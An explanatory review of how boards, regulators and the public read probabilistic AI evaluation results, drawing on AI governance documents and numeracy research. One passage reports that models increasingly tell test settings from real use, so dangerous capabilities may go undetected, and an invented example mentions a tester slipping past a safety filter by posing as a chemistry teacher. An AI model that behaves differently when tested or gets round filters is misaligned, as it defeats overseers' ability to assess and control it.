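# How well non-experts understand probabilistic AI evaluation results, and the role of numeracy

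## What an AI evaluation result says and who has to read it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes and independent testers also run evaluations. Some evaluations test ordinary useful skills, such as writing code, while others test for dangerous ones, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results are mostly reported as probabilities, percentages and proportions, or as words that stand in for them, and many of the people who act on them are not statisticians. How well those people understand a result depends partly on how the evaluator presents it and partly on their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, which psychologists measure with short tests.

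### How an evaluation produces a number

An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, with instructions and tools, and applies a scoring rule to the results. A test of hacking skill might use 200 small computer systems, each with a hidden file, and score the model on whether it retrieves each file. The success rate is the share of test items or attempts on which the model met the scoring rule, so a model that retrieved 120 of the files has a success rate of 120/200, or 60%.

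The choices behind that figure can change it greatly. AI models usually produce their output partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. Suppose a model gets ten attempts at each task and succeeds on exactly three of them for every task. An evaluator who averages over attempts reports 30%, one who counts a task as solved if any attempt works reports 100%, and one who requires all ten to work reports 0%. All three figures correctly describe the same results. Which one is useful depends on the concern. A criminal who can keep retrying needs only one success, while a hospital automating a routine job needs the tool to work every time.

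The 200 tasks are also only a sample. Evaluators want to know the model's success rate across the far larger number of similar systems that an attacker might meet, and that rate is unknown. With a different 200 tasks, the model might have scored 57% or 64%. The 60% is therefore an estimate, and a careful evaluator reports it with a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample. For 120 successes on 200 independent tasks, the usual 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. If evaluators repeatedly drew new sets of 200 tasks and computed a range from each in the same way, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate.

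The interval accounts for chance variation in sampling and very little else. It does not widen if the test systems are easier to break into than real ones, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

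### Five forms of result

Readers of evaluation reports meet several kinds of output, often on the same page. The examples in this table are inventions.

| Output | Example | What a reader needs to know to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The model completed 60% of the hacking tasks. | What the tasks were, and what counted as completing one |
| Error rate | The safety filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests. | Which requests the 1% is a share of |
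| Interval | The success rate was 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%. | What the 95% refers to |
| Forecast probability | Forecasters see a 20% chance that some model will complete 90% of the tasks by the end of 2027. | Which event, by which date, would settle the question |
| Worded risk rating | The likelihood of serious misuse is low. | What range of probabilities the writer had in mind |

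Success rates, error rates and intervals come from counting, and in principle a sceptic could repeat the count. A forecast concerns an event that will either happen or not, and a forecast of 20% is the forecasters' judgement of how likely it is. Because one outcome cannot prove that judgement right or wrong, testing it takes a long run of forecasts, in which about a fifth of the events rated at 20% should come true. Such forecasts do reach people in government. Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers a sense of the range of outcomes.

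Developers' own risk documents often use worded ratings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devotes one chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) to misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. According to the chapter's headings, one severe and undetected form of misalignment is "very unlikely". Of the four supporting claims that follow, two use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely". These ratings can be consistent, because several separate pieces of moderate evidence can add up to a strong case. But a reader has to distinguish three degrees of unlikelihood to follow the argument.

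### Who receives the results

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues point out, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. Company boards, the European Union's AI Office and the Californian public now all receive evaluation results under a duty of some kind, but the information they get differs considerably from one duty to another.

Directors encounter evaluation results through safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores involve the scorers' own judgement, and they rate what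 the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do. Thresholds often rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and it was unclear who held the final decision or a veto. If a director working under such a framework learns that a model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, she has to work out for herself whether that figure is severe.

Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, is voluntary. It commits the company to publishing Risk Reports, with some redactions, that combine capabilities, threat scenarios and safeguards into an assessment of the overall level of risk, and that explain whether the company believes the benefits justify it. The board has to read these reports and, in some cases, give its approval as well. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,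 an analysis of the February 2026 version by the research organisation GovAI, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of Anthropic's directors, must give approval when the company goes ahead partly on the ground of marginal risk, meaning the risk that its own model adds to what other developers have already created. In April 2026 Anthropic added a requirement to brief the Trust regularly and authorised the Trust to request outside review of the Risk Reports.

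In Europe the main text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and this chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

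The code involves boards as well as regulators. A signatory can satisfy the measure on responsibilities partly by assigning oversight of systemic risk to a specific committee of its supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October, identifies this measure as the one most in need of clarification. Neither this measure nor its two companion measures, on resources and on risk culture, requires the directors concerned to have any statistical training. But the resources that a company must provide include "access to information and knowledge", which might cover a course or an adviser.

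The fullest set of results goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report containing all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The report must describe the tasks, the scoring and any comparison with human performance, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office normally gets access by the day of release, although a signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report. Signatories update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

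The code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm but leaves the form of the estimate largely open. They may give a score such as "moderate", a probability distribution, or a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against impact. The matrix may pair a likelihood of "unlikely" with an impact of "high", or a percentage range with a sum in euros. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and they may give this as a range of dates or a probability distribution. An official could therefore find every kind of output in the table above in one company's filings.

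Some readers at the AI Office are specialists. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a computer scientist from Oxford is its lead scientific adviser and that a panel of 60 independent AI experts supports its enforcement work. The drafting chairs still thought the office was understaffed and backed a call to expand its safety unit to 100 staff. The office's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* it sent developers its first formal requests for information within the month, some of them about independent external evaluations. Specialists can check the working behind a figure, but the senior officials and politicians who have to act on their advice are probably closer to the general reader.

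Members of the public get less, because under the European code developers publish a summarised version of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. The enacted text, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. When such a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

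The act's definition of a catastrophic risk requires that the model contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no number for the probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting, but each developer chooses the form of the summary it must publish and need not give an interval, a sample size or even a percentage. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, though Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows that they must describe the character of the redactions and justify them, as far as those same concerns permit. Developers send summaries of risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by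 default every three months, and the public does not see them.

Businesses that buy AI systems also read evaluations, even without such a law. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST about a draft guide to testing language models, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports and invites their comments. However, the guide is mainly for the technical staff who carry out the evaluations.

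### Comprehension, trust and decision

A reader comprehends a result if she can say correctly what it means. Comprehension is separate from trusting the result and from deciding what to do about it. Suppose a director reads that a safety filter caught 90% of the harmful requests in a test. She understands the figure if she can say that about 10 in every 100 harmful test requests got through, and that she still does not know how many harmless requests the filter blocked. She may understand this but not believe the result, perhaps because the company's own staff wrote the test. A colleague may mistake the 90% for the share of blocked requests that were harmful, trust it completely and vote for release. Two other directors may both understand and believe the figure but vote in opposite ways because they disagree about how much harm the product's benefits can justify.

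On paper, the European code separates some of these steps. A developer first estimates the probability and severity of harm, then compares the risk with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin, and only then decides whether to proceed. Understanding the evaluation results well helps with the comparison, but it cannot determine what the criteria should be.

Research on readers often measures only one of three things: whether they understand a result, whether they trust it, or what they do with it. If people trust a forecast more when it comes with a range, that does not show that they know what the range means. If a chart leads more patients to accept a treatment, they may have understood the odds better, or the chart may just have persuaded them. Whether people can repeat a percentage correctly gives little indication of what they would do with it.

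Few experiments have directly studied readers of AI evaluations. Most of the relevant evidence comes from medicine, where patients and doctors interpret test results and treatment risks, and from weather forecasting, climate science and intelligence analysis. Some of it should carry over well, since the arithmetic of false alarms is the same for a cancer screen and a misuse filter. Other findings are less certain to apply, because a patient usually has a few figures to consider about her own body, whereas a director has a long document about a technology, staff to brief her on it, and often a commercial interest in the result. Weather forecasters can also check what they mean by "unlikely" against thousands of past days, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

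## How numeracy is defined and measured

Numeracy ranges from counting change to judging whether a set of data supports a claim. Someone reading an AI evaluation mostly needs the part that psychologists call statistical numeracy. In *Measuring Risk Literacy*, Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) define this as understanding how to compute with probabilities and statistics, including comparing proportions and converting them between forms. A reader with this skill can see that 1 in 200 is a smaller risk than 1%, and can work out that a filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of 40,000 harmless requests blocks 200 of them.

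The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines numeracy more broadly in *Adult numeracy skills*, as reasoning critically with any mathematical information that adults meet in life. Its survey of adult skills, the main international one, includes tasks with interactive charts and simple spreadsheets. Experimenters rarely have time for that much testing, so most research on how people read risks relies on short tests, some with only one question.

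### Confidence and charts

Numeracy can also be measured by asking people how good they are with numbers, which is quicker than testing them. Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues developed the Subjective Numeracy Scale for this purpose, with 703 members of the public at two hospitals (*Measuring Numeracy without a Math Test*, 2007). Four of its eight questions are about skill at particular operations, such as working with fractions, and four are about preferences, such as how often a person finds numerical information useful. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with scores on an eleven-item maths test, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squared, these correlations mean that self-ratings accounted for only 40% to 46% of the variation in test scores.

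Subjective numeracy seems to reflect people's motivation to use numbers more than their ability to do so, according to Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2023), in *The numeric understanding measures*. Sobkow (2020), in *Multiple numeric competencies predict decision outcomes beyond fluid intelligence and cognitive reflection*, found that people who rated their numerical abilities higher had experienced more bad outcomes from real-life decisions. That is a single, rather surprising result, but people's belief that they are good with figures is still weak evidence that they will read one correctly.

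Rolison, Morsanyi and Peters (2020), in *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, measured maths anxiety, subjective numeracy and tested numeracy separately, because earlier research had linked all three to people's understanding of health risks.

Graph literacy is the ability to read charts and draw correct conclusions from them. The short numeracy tests contain no charts, so a high score gives no direct evidence that someone will notice a vertical axis that starts at 50%. The OECD's survey measures the two abilities together. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, adults at Level 2 can interpret doughnut charts and stacked bars, and those at Level 5, the highest, can choose the best type of graph for a data set.

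### The older tests and why graduates find them easy

Schwartz and colleagues published a three-question test in 1997 in a study of how women understood the benefit of breast cancer screening. Test-takers estimate how many heads will come up in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, work out how many of 1,000 people will win a prize if each has a 1% chance, and convert a 1 in 1,000 chance into a percentage.

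Many people struggle with these conversions. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, reports that in a national survey in the United States, about 40% of the general population could not work out 1% of 1,000, and about 75% could not convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage (0.1%). A quarter could not identify the largest risk among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Small percentages are common in AI evaluations, where a developer may report that a safeguard fails on 0.1% of attempts.

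Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001), in *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples*, expanded the three-item test to eleven items by adding questions about health risks. In one, people work out how many of 1,000 people would get a disease if each had a 10% chance of getting it. They tested 463 well-educated adults aged 40 and over. Only 18% answered all three original questions correctly, and 32% answered all the new ones correctly. Between 16% and 20% got even the simplest items wrong, such as choosing the largest of 1%, 5% and 10%.

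Cokely and colleagues also conclude from that research that performance did not necessarily depend on whether a question was about medicine, money or gambling. This gives some reason to expect scores on a health-themed test to be somewhat informative about readers of AI evaluations too.

The eleven-item scale is too easy to rank people in younger and more academic groups, because most of them score at or near the maximum. Cokely and colleagues gave it to 300 people in Berlin with an average age of about 26, most of them current or former university students. The average score was 9.7 out of 11, and nobody scored below 5. They also cite a study of trainee doctors in the UK, who averaged 95%, with 64% getting every question right. An experimenter who used the scale on senior officials might conclude that numeracy made no difference to how they read a report, when the test had been too easy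 to detect differences in their numeracy.

### The Berlin Numeracy Test

Cokely and colleagues designed the Berlin Numeracy Test for educated people. They tried out 28 questions, including 12 from the older scales, on the Berlin group and kept four. One is about the chance that a man picked at random in a small town sings in the choir, two are about unusual dice, and one is about mushrooms.

In the mushroom question, a fifth of the mushrooms in a forest are red. Of the red ones, 20% are poisonous, and of the others, 5% are. The task is to find the chance that a poisonous mushroom is red. It helps to imagine 1,000 mushrooms, of which 200 are red and 800 are not. Among the red ones, 20% of 200 gives 40 poisonous mushrooms. Among the others, 5% of 800 also gives 40. So 40 of the 80 poisonous mushrooms are red, and the answer is 50%. In probabilities, the same calculation is:

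P(red, given poisonous) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5

A person who answers 20% has given the share of red mushrooms that are poisonous instead of the share of poisonous mushrooms that are red. An official faces the same kind of problem when she knows how often a misuse filter flags harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones, and wants to know what share of the flagged requests are harmful.

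The test has a paper version with all four questions and an adaptive computer version. The adaptive version starts with a question that about half of educated people answer correctly, then gives a harder question after a right answer or an easier one after a wrong answer. After two or three questions, the program places the person in one of four bands, each meant to hold a quarter of educated test-takers. This version takes less than three minutes.

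The table compares the tests in the Berlin group. Its last three columns show how well each test predicted people's answers to five questions about everyday risks, such as those in weather forecasts, cancer screening and claims about toothpaste. A coefficient of 0 would mean the test did not help predict those answers.

| Test | Average score | Internal consistency | Prediction, test alone | With intelligence held constant | With cognitive reflection held constant |
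|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 3 items | 2.4 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Lipkus, 11 items | 9.7 of 11 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Berlin, paper, 4 items | 1.6 of 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Berlin, adaptive, 2–3 items | 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 4 | Not calculable | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The Berlin test spread educated people's scores fairly well across its bands, though not in every sample. Among 2,379 students from 14 countries, 23% scored in the lowest band and 31% in the highest. But 75% of the Chinese sample, from the elite Tsinghua University, scored in the top band, compared with 4% of the Spanish sample, from the University of Granada. These differences are between students at particular universities, so they don't show how whole countries compare.

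The Berlin test can be too hard for the general public. When Cokely and colleagues gave it to 1,612 Americans who did paid online tasks, 49% scored in the lowest band. They suggest adding the three Schwartz questions for such groups. In another sample of 206 people, the combined scores were spread evenly around the middle.

Many research volunteers have also seen the questions before, so Silverstein and colleagues wrote 84 new or modified questions whose answers could not be found online. They used 13 of these to build an adaptive test that gives each person four questions.

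### How far a score can be trusted

The internal consistency figures in the table measure how closely a person's answers to different items on a test agree. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.7, and every test in the table falls short, as very short tests tend to. Cokely and colleagues also report a high correlation of 0.91 between two sittings of the Berlin test five days apart, but their statistics imply that only 13 people took part. The tests look good enough for comparing groups of readers, but it would be a mistake to use one to decide whether a particular board member can cope with a risk report.

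Numeracy scores modestly predict how well people understand everyday risks. People in the lowest band of the adaptive Berlin test answered 68% of the everyday risk questions correctly, compared with 84% for people in the highest band. The strongest coefficient in the table, 0.34, corresponds to about 12% of the variation between people, while the older scales' 0.20 corresponds to 4%. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since five questions measure understanding only crudely, but much of it probably comes from other differences between readers.

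Silverstein and colleagues found a similar pattern among 600 online participants. In one task, people read an advertisement for a toothpaste that halves the occurrence of gum inflammation and chose which additional fact would best help them judge its benefit. Only 26% chose the right answer, which was the risk for people who do not use the toothpaste. People who scored higher on the numeracy tests generally gave better answers, but none of the tests predicted who would be less swayed by seeing exam results as the percentage wrong instead of the percentage right.

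### Is numeracy just intelligence?

The Berlin data give some support to the idea that these tests measure general reasoning ability rather than skill with numbers in particular. Scores on the paper version correlated at 0.53 with a short form of Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns, and at 0.56 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three maths puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The correlation with the older eleven-item numeracy scale was similar, at 0.50, although the bunching of scores at the top of that scale probably lowered this figure.

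Numeracy still helps to predict how people understand risks after researchers take intelligence into account. As the table shows, holding Raven's scores constant lowered the paper version's coefficient only from 0.34 to 0.31. When Silverstein and colleagues adjusted for both Raven's matrices and vocabulary, most of the effects of numeracy barely changed, but the effect shrank on a task that tested whether people gave consistent probabilities, such as not rating an event as more likely within one year than within five. Sobkow, Olszewska and Traczyk (2021) also report that several kinds of numerical skill predicted decisions even after accounting for fluid intelligence.

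Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that this reply has a weakness, because their adjustment does not correct for the imperfect reliability of the tests. Ten matrix puzzles measure intelligence only roughly, so the analysis may attribute to numeracy an effect of the part of intelligence that the puzzles missed.

The Cognitive Reflection Test raises a different difficulty because its puzzles require some arithmetic. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, used people's answers to separate numerical ability from the tendency to check a first intuition. They found that numerical ability accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, and that the tendency to check added nothing. If they are right, holding the Cognitive Reflection Test constant removes part of numeracy itself, and the last column of the table understates what numeracy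 contributes. The point is contested. In a commentary on the paper, Pennycook and Ross (2016) objected to how Sinayev and Peters set up a contest between two hypotheses, one of them attributed to other researchers.

Training offers a more direct test, because a skill that people can learn in a few months is unlikely to be just general intelligence. Silverstein and colleagues cite an experiment with college students in which improving their numeracy protected their financial literacy and healthy behaviours over a semester. On balance, numeracy looks like a partly separate skill that overlaps heavily with general reasoning. The overlap hardly matters for predicting who will misread a percentage, but it matters more for remedies, because a short course can teach someone to handle percentages but probably cannot improve their general reasoning.

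### How numerate adults are

The best recent population figures come from the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. It reports numeracy on a scale from 0 to 500, divided into six levels. The shares below are averages across the participating OECD members, and the descriptions are simplified.

| Level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can typically do |
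|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with small whole numbers |
| 1 | 16.3% | Do basic calculations and find a single figure in a simple table or chart |
| 2 | 30.6% | Carry out calculations with several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Combine several sources of data and handle more formal mathematical language |
| 4 | 12.2% | Solve problems in unfamiliar settings and evaluate a broad range of mathematical information |
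| 5 | 1.7% | Judge whether a set of data supports or refutes a claim |

About a quarter of adults were at Level 1 or below on the OECD's numeracy scale, and about 14% reached Level 4 or 5. According to the OECD, people at those top levels can interpret complex graphs and critically evaluate statistical claims. The OECD's material doesn't place AI evaluation reports on this scale, but a document full of error rates, intervals and caveats about the test sample seems closer to Level 4 than to Level 2.

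The average score was 263, which falls in Level 2. Finland had the highest average, at 294, and Chile the lowest, at 214. Germany averaged 273, England 268, France 257 and the United States 249. Of the 27 countries that also took part in the previous round about a decade earlier, eight improved in numeracy, twelve stayed about the same and seven declined.

Evaluation reports also contain a lot of prose, so weak reading can be as much of an obstacle as weak arithmetic. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, published in July 2026, reports that an average of 31% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy. In the United States, the share was 37%.

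Directors and senior officials are better educated than the average adult, but a degree is an imperfect guide to numeracy. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* warns that qualifications do not always reflect people's skills, even at the time they earn them. Among graduates aged 25 to 65, those who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 304 points in numeracy, and those who had studied anything else averaged 285. Both averages fall in Level 3, which starts at 276. Because the second average is only nine points above that threshold, a substantial minority of graduates in law, business or the humanities probably score at Level 2 or below.

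These survey levels cannot be converted into scores on the Berlin test or the older scales, and even the short tests are not interchangeable. Bor-de Vries, Boels and colleagues (2027), in *Assessing What Counts*, compared nine numeracy instruments from research on consumers' financial difficulties. Each covered only a limited part of numeracy, and their questions differed in complexity. Two studies may reach different conclusions about how much numeracy matters because they tested different skills.

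## What numeracy changes in the reading of a probability

Numeracy scores modestly predict who will misunderstand a risk, but they do not reveal what less numerate readers do differently. Psychologists have studied four differences: whether readers convert a figure into its other forms, whether they notice the denominator, how much weight they give a figure that comes with a story, and what feeling the figure evokes. Their participants were mostly students, patients or online volunteers, who read about exam marks, illness, bets and terrorism. An invented line from an AI evaluation report can illustrate how each difference might affect a director or an official:

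> *Illustration:* The safety filter blocked 90% of harmful requests (360 of 400), compared with 85% (68 of 80) for the previous version.

### Converting a figure into its other forms

Almost any director could work out, if asked, that a filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests lets 10% through. But a director who does not think to work this out may be reassured by "90% blocked" and alarmed by "10% got through".

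Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and decision making*, tested for this kind of inconsistency with exam results. Participants rated the work of five psychology students from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Some read that a student called Emily got 74% of her exam right, and others that she got 26% wrong. Participants gave higher ratings when they saw the percentage correct, and this framing effect was stronger among the less numerate. This result held after the researchers adjusted for participants' self-reported scores on the SAT, a US college admission test.

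Later evidence is mixed. As the previous section noted, numeracy did not predict who would resist the framing in Silverstein and colleagues' similar exam task. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) did find that framing affected less numerate people more. In that study, 108 marketing students rated outcomes such as "200 of 600 people saved" or "400 will die" from −3 to +3. Across three scenarios, the less numerate half gave average ratings of 0.73 to the positive wording and −0.54 to the negative. The more numerate half gave 0.35 and −0.05, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the "less numerate" students had answered between five and nine of eleven numeracy questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with basic percentages. Numeracy probably weakens the effect of a single wording, but not reliably enough to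 predict how a particular reader will respond.

Whether a probability is given as a percentage or a count can also matter. In another of the 2006 experiments, people judged the danger of discharging a psychiatric patient after reading that of every 100 similar patients, either "10%" or "10" would commit an act of violence. *Numeracy and risk perception*, a set of slides by Peters, shows the average risk ratings on a chart that runs from 1 to 5. Less numerate people averaged 2.5 with the percentage and 3.9 with the count, while more numerate people averaged 3.7 and 3.8. The statistics on the slide imply a sample of only 46 people, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

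The experiment does not show which rating of Mr Jones was right, as Peters notes in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*. The numerate participants were more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Professional experience does not guarantee consistency. Peters also describes a study by Slovic and colleagues in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed a similar patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would be violent, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of violence.

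The developer in the illustration could have written that the filter blocked 90% of requests, that 10% got through, or that 40 out of 400 got through. If the medical and exam findings carry over, less numerate directors' opinion of the filter would be more likely to depend on which version they read.

### Noticing the denominator

Peters and her colleagues also offered people a prize for drawing a coloured jelly bean from a bowl. One bowl held 9 coloured beans and 91 white ones, which gave a 9% chance of winning. The other held 1 coloured bean and 9 white ones, which gave a 10% chance. Among the less numerate participants, 33% chose the larger bowl, compared with 5% of the more numerate. The less numerate participants who chose it tended to explain that it gave them more chances to win. They had looked at the number of winning beans without considering the total in the bowl, an error psychologists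 call denominator neglect.

People can make this error even when the odds differ more. The online essay *The Affect Heuristic* describes an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which people often preferred a draw with 7 winning beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. Peters cites a study by Yamagishi in which people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people (12.86%) as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of the population, although the first is only about half as deadly.

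In the illustration, 40 of 400 harmful requests got past the new filter, and 12 of 80 got past the old one. An official who compares only the counts will conclude that the filter has become worse, although its failure rate fell from 15% to 10%. Most of the less numerate participants still picked the better bowl of jelly beans, but they could see both denominators at once. An evaluation report may give the two test sizes many pages apart, or leave one out.

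### Weighing figures against stories

Evaluation reports often describe individual failures alongside the overall rates. The nearest well-studied equivalent is the intelligence forecast, in which an analyst sets out the evidence for a threat. In his doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann (2007) notes that US analysts have traditionally written such forecasts as narratives and rarely given numerical probabilities. He argues for including them and tests how readers use them.

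Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, studied how lay readers interpret stated probabilities. According to Peters's slides, one sample had 58 people, 91% of them graduate students. They read three simulated forecasts of a terrorist attack, each with a narrative, a worst case of 1,000 deaths and injuries, and a stated probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. The less numerate readers' own estimates of the likelihood changed little with the stated probability. These readers relied more on how they perceived the narrative evidence. Peters reports a similar insensitivity to the size of the numbers in research on breast cancer patients and the benefits of the drug tamoxifen.

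Relying on the narrative may be reasonable. An analyst's "5%" is a judgement, and a reader who finds the evidence alarming has some reason to think it too low. Dieckmann and colleagues assume that people use each kind of information to the extent that they find it accurate and trustworthy. Some of the less numerate readers may therefore have distrusted the number rather than misunderstood it. This defence is weaker for a measured rate such as 360 out of 400, because one vivid failure is almost no evidence of how often failures occur.

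Across his studies, Dieckmann also found that readers rated forecasts with numerical estimates as more useful, even though the narrative affected their perceptions of risk more than the stated likelihood did. So asking directors whether they want numbers in a report is a poor way to find out whether they will use them.

Stories may also change what people do without changing the probability they would state. In *The narrative bias revisited*, which reports experiments on how people judge risk, narratives had the strongest effect on a non-numerical rating of risk, which was also the best predictor of what people intended to do. When participants gave probabilities, their answers mainly followed the statistics. Suppose the invented report also describes how a tester got past the filter by posing as a chemistry teacher. A director might correctly repeat that 10% of harmful requests got through,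 yet vote as though the tester's success were typical.

The same experiments suggest that readers take in the proportion of stories that go each way, since adding more stories in the same proportion had no effect. This supports choosing examples at random, as the European code of practice requires for the samples in Model Reports. But the code's minimum of five samples is too few to convey a rate. If the filter fails on 10% of requests, five random examples will include no failures 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

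### The feeling a figure evokes

People can know what a number is and still have no sense of whether it is good or bad. Percentages are relatively easy to judge because everyone knows they run from 0 to 100. *The Affect Heuristic* describes an experiment in which one group rated their support for a measure that would save 150 lives, and another group rated a measure that would save 98% of 150 lives. Average support was 10.4 for the first measure and 13.6 for the second, even though the second would save three fewer people. A figure of 98% is clearly close to the maximum, whereas 150 lives could be a lot or a little.

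Numerate people also respond to feelings, but more of those feelings seem to come from the numbers. In the jelly-bean experiment, they reported clearer negative feelings about the 9% chance, and these feelings appeared to lead them to choose the other bowl. The nine winning beans had more influence on the less numerate.

An experiment with bets shows how a comparison can create such a feeling. One group rated a bet with a 7/36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise nothing, on a scale from 0 to 20. Another group rated the same bet with a loss of 5 cents in place of nothing. The expected values, meaning the average winnings over many plays, are:

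No loss: (7/36 × $9) = $1.75

With the loss: (7/36 × $9) − (29/36 × $0.05) = $1.71

The second bet is slightly worse, but people rated it 14.9 on average, compared with 9.4 for the first. According to Peters, people had no clear feeling about $9 on its own, but $9 looked very good next to a loss of 5 cents. When her team repeated the experiment in 2006, the more numerate participants preferred the worse bet, while the less numerate rated both about the same.

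In the illustration, the old filter's 85% makes the new filter's 90% look like progress. If the developer had printed a competitor's 99%, the same 90% would look poor. Neither comparison shows whether a filter that misses one harmful request in ten is safe enough. Numerate directors may respond most strongly to whichever comparison the developer chooses.

### Two explanations

Peters explains these results with two modes of thinking, one slow and deliberate and the other fast and based on feeling. In many such theories, deliberation mainly corrects mistaken intuitions, but in Peters's version each mode also informs the other. Numerate people convert and compare numbers more, which gives them clear feelings that guide their decisions. Less numerate people draw their feelings more from the wording, stories, their current mood, or their trust in the experts.

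Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, psychologists at Cornell University, give a different explanation. In their fuzzy-trace theory, a reader forms several mental representations of a number at once. The verbatim representation is the exact figure, such as 10%. Gist representations capture its essential meaning, which may be a ranking ("more than last year") or a simple category ("some" as opposed to "none"). People know the exact figure but tend to base decisions on the gist, and experts do so even more than novices. *Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making* gives the example of cancer risk. A fall from 5% to 4% is the same size as a fall from 1% to 0%, but only the second takes a person from low risk to no risk.

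Under this theory, cutting the filter's failure rate from 10% to 9% would leave the gist unchanged, since some harmful requests would still get through. A test with no failures would change the gist to "none get through", and a director might then treat the filter as safe. But a filter that fails on 1% of requests has about a 45% chance of passing 80 independent tests without a failure.

The two approaches differ most clearly over a problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. In one version, people choose between saving 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most take the certain option. In the other version, they choose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Most take the gamble, although the outcomes and odds are the same as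 in the first version.

If this reversal comes from a failure to work through the numbers, numerate people should show it less. Under fuzzy-trace theory, they should show it too, because it comes from comparing categories such as "some" and "none". Saving some people for certain sounds better than a gamble that saves either some or none, but when the options describe deaths, a chance that nobody dies sounds better than the certainty that some will.

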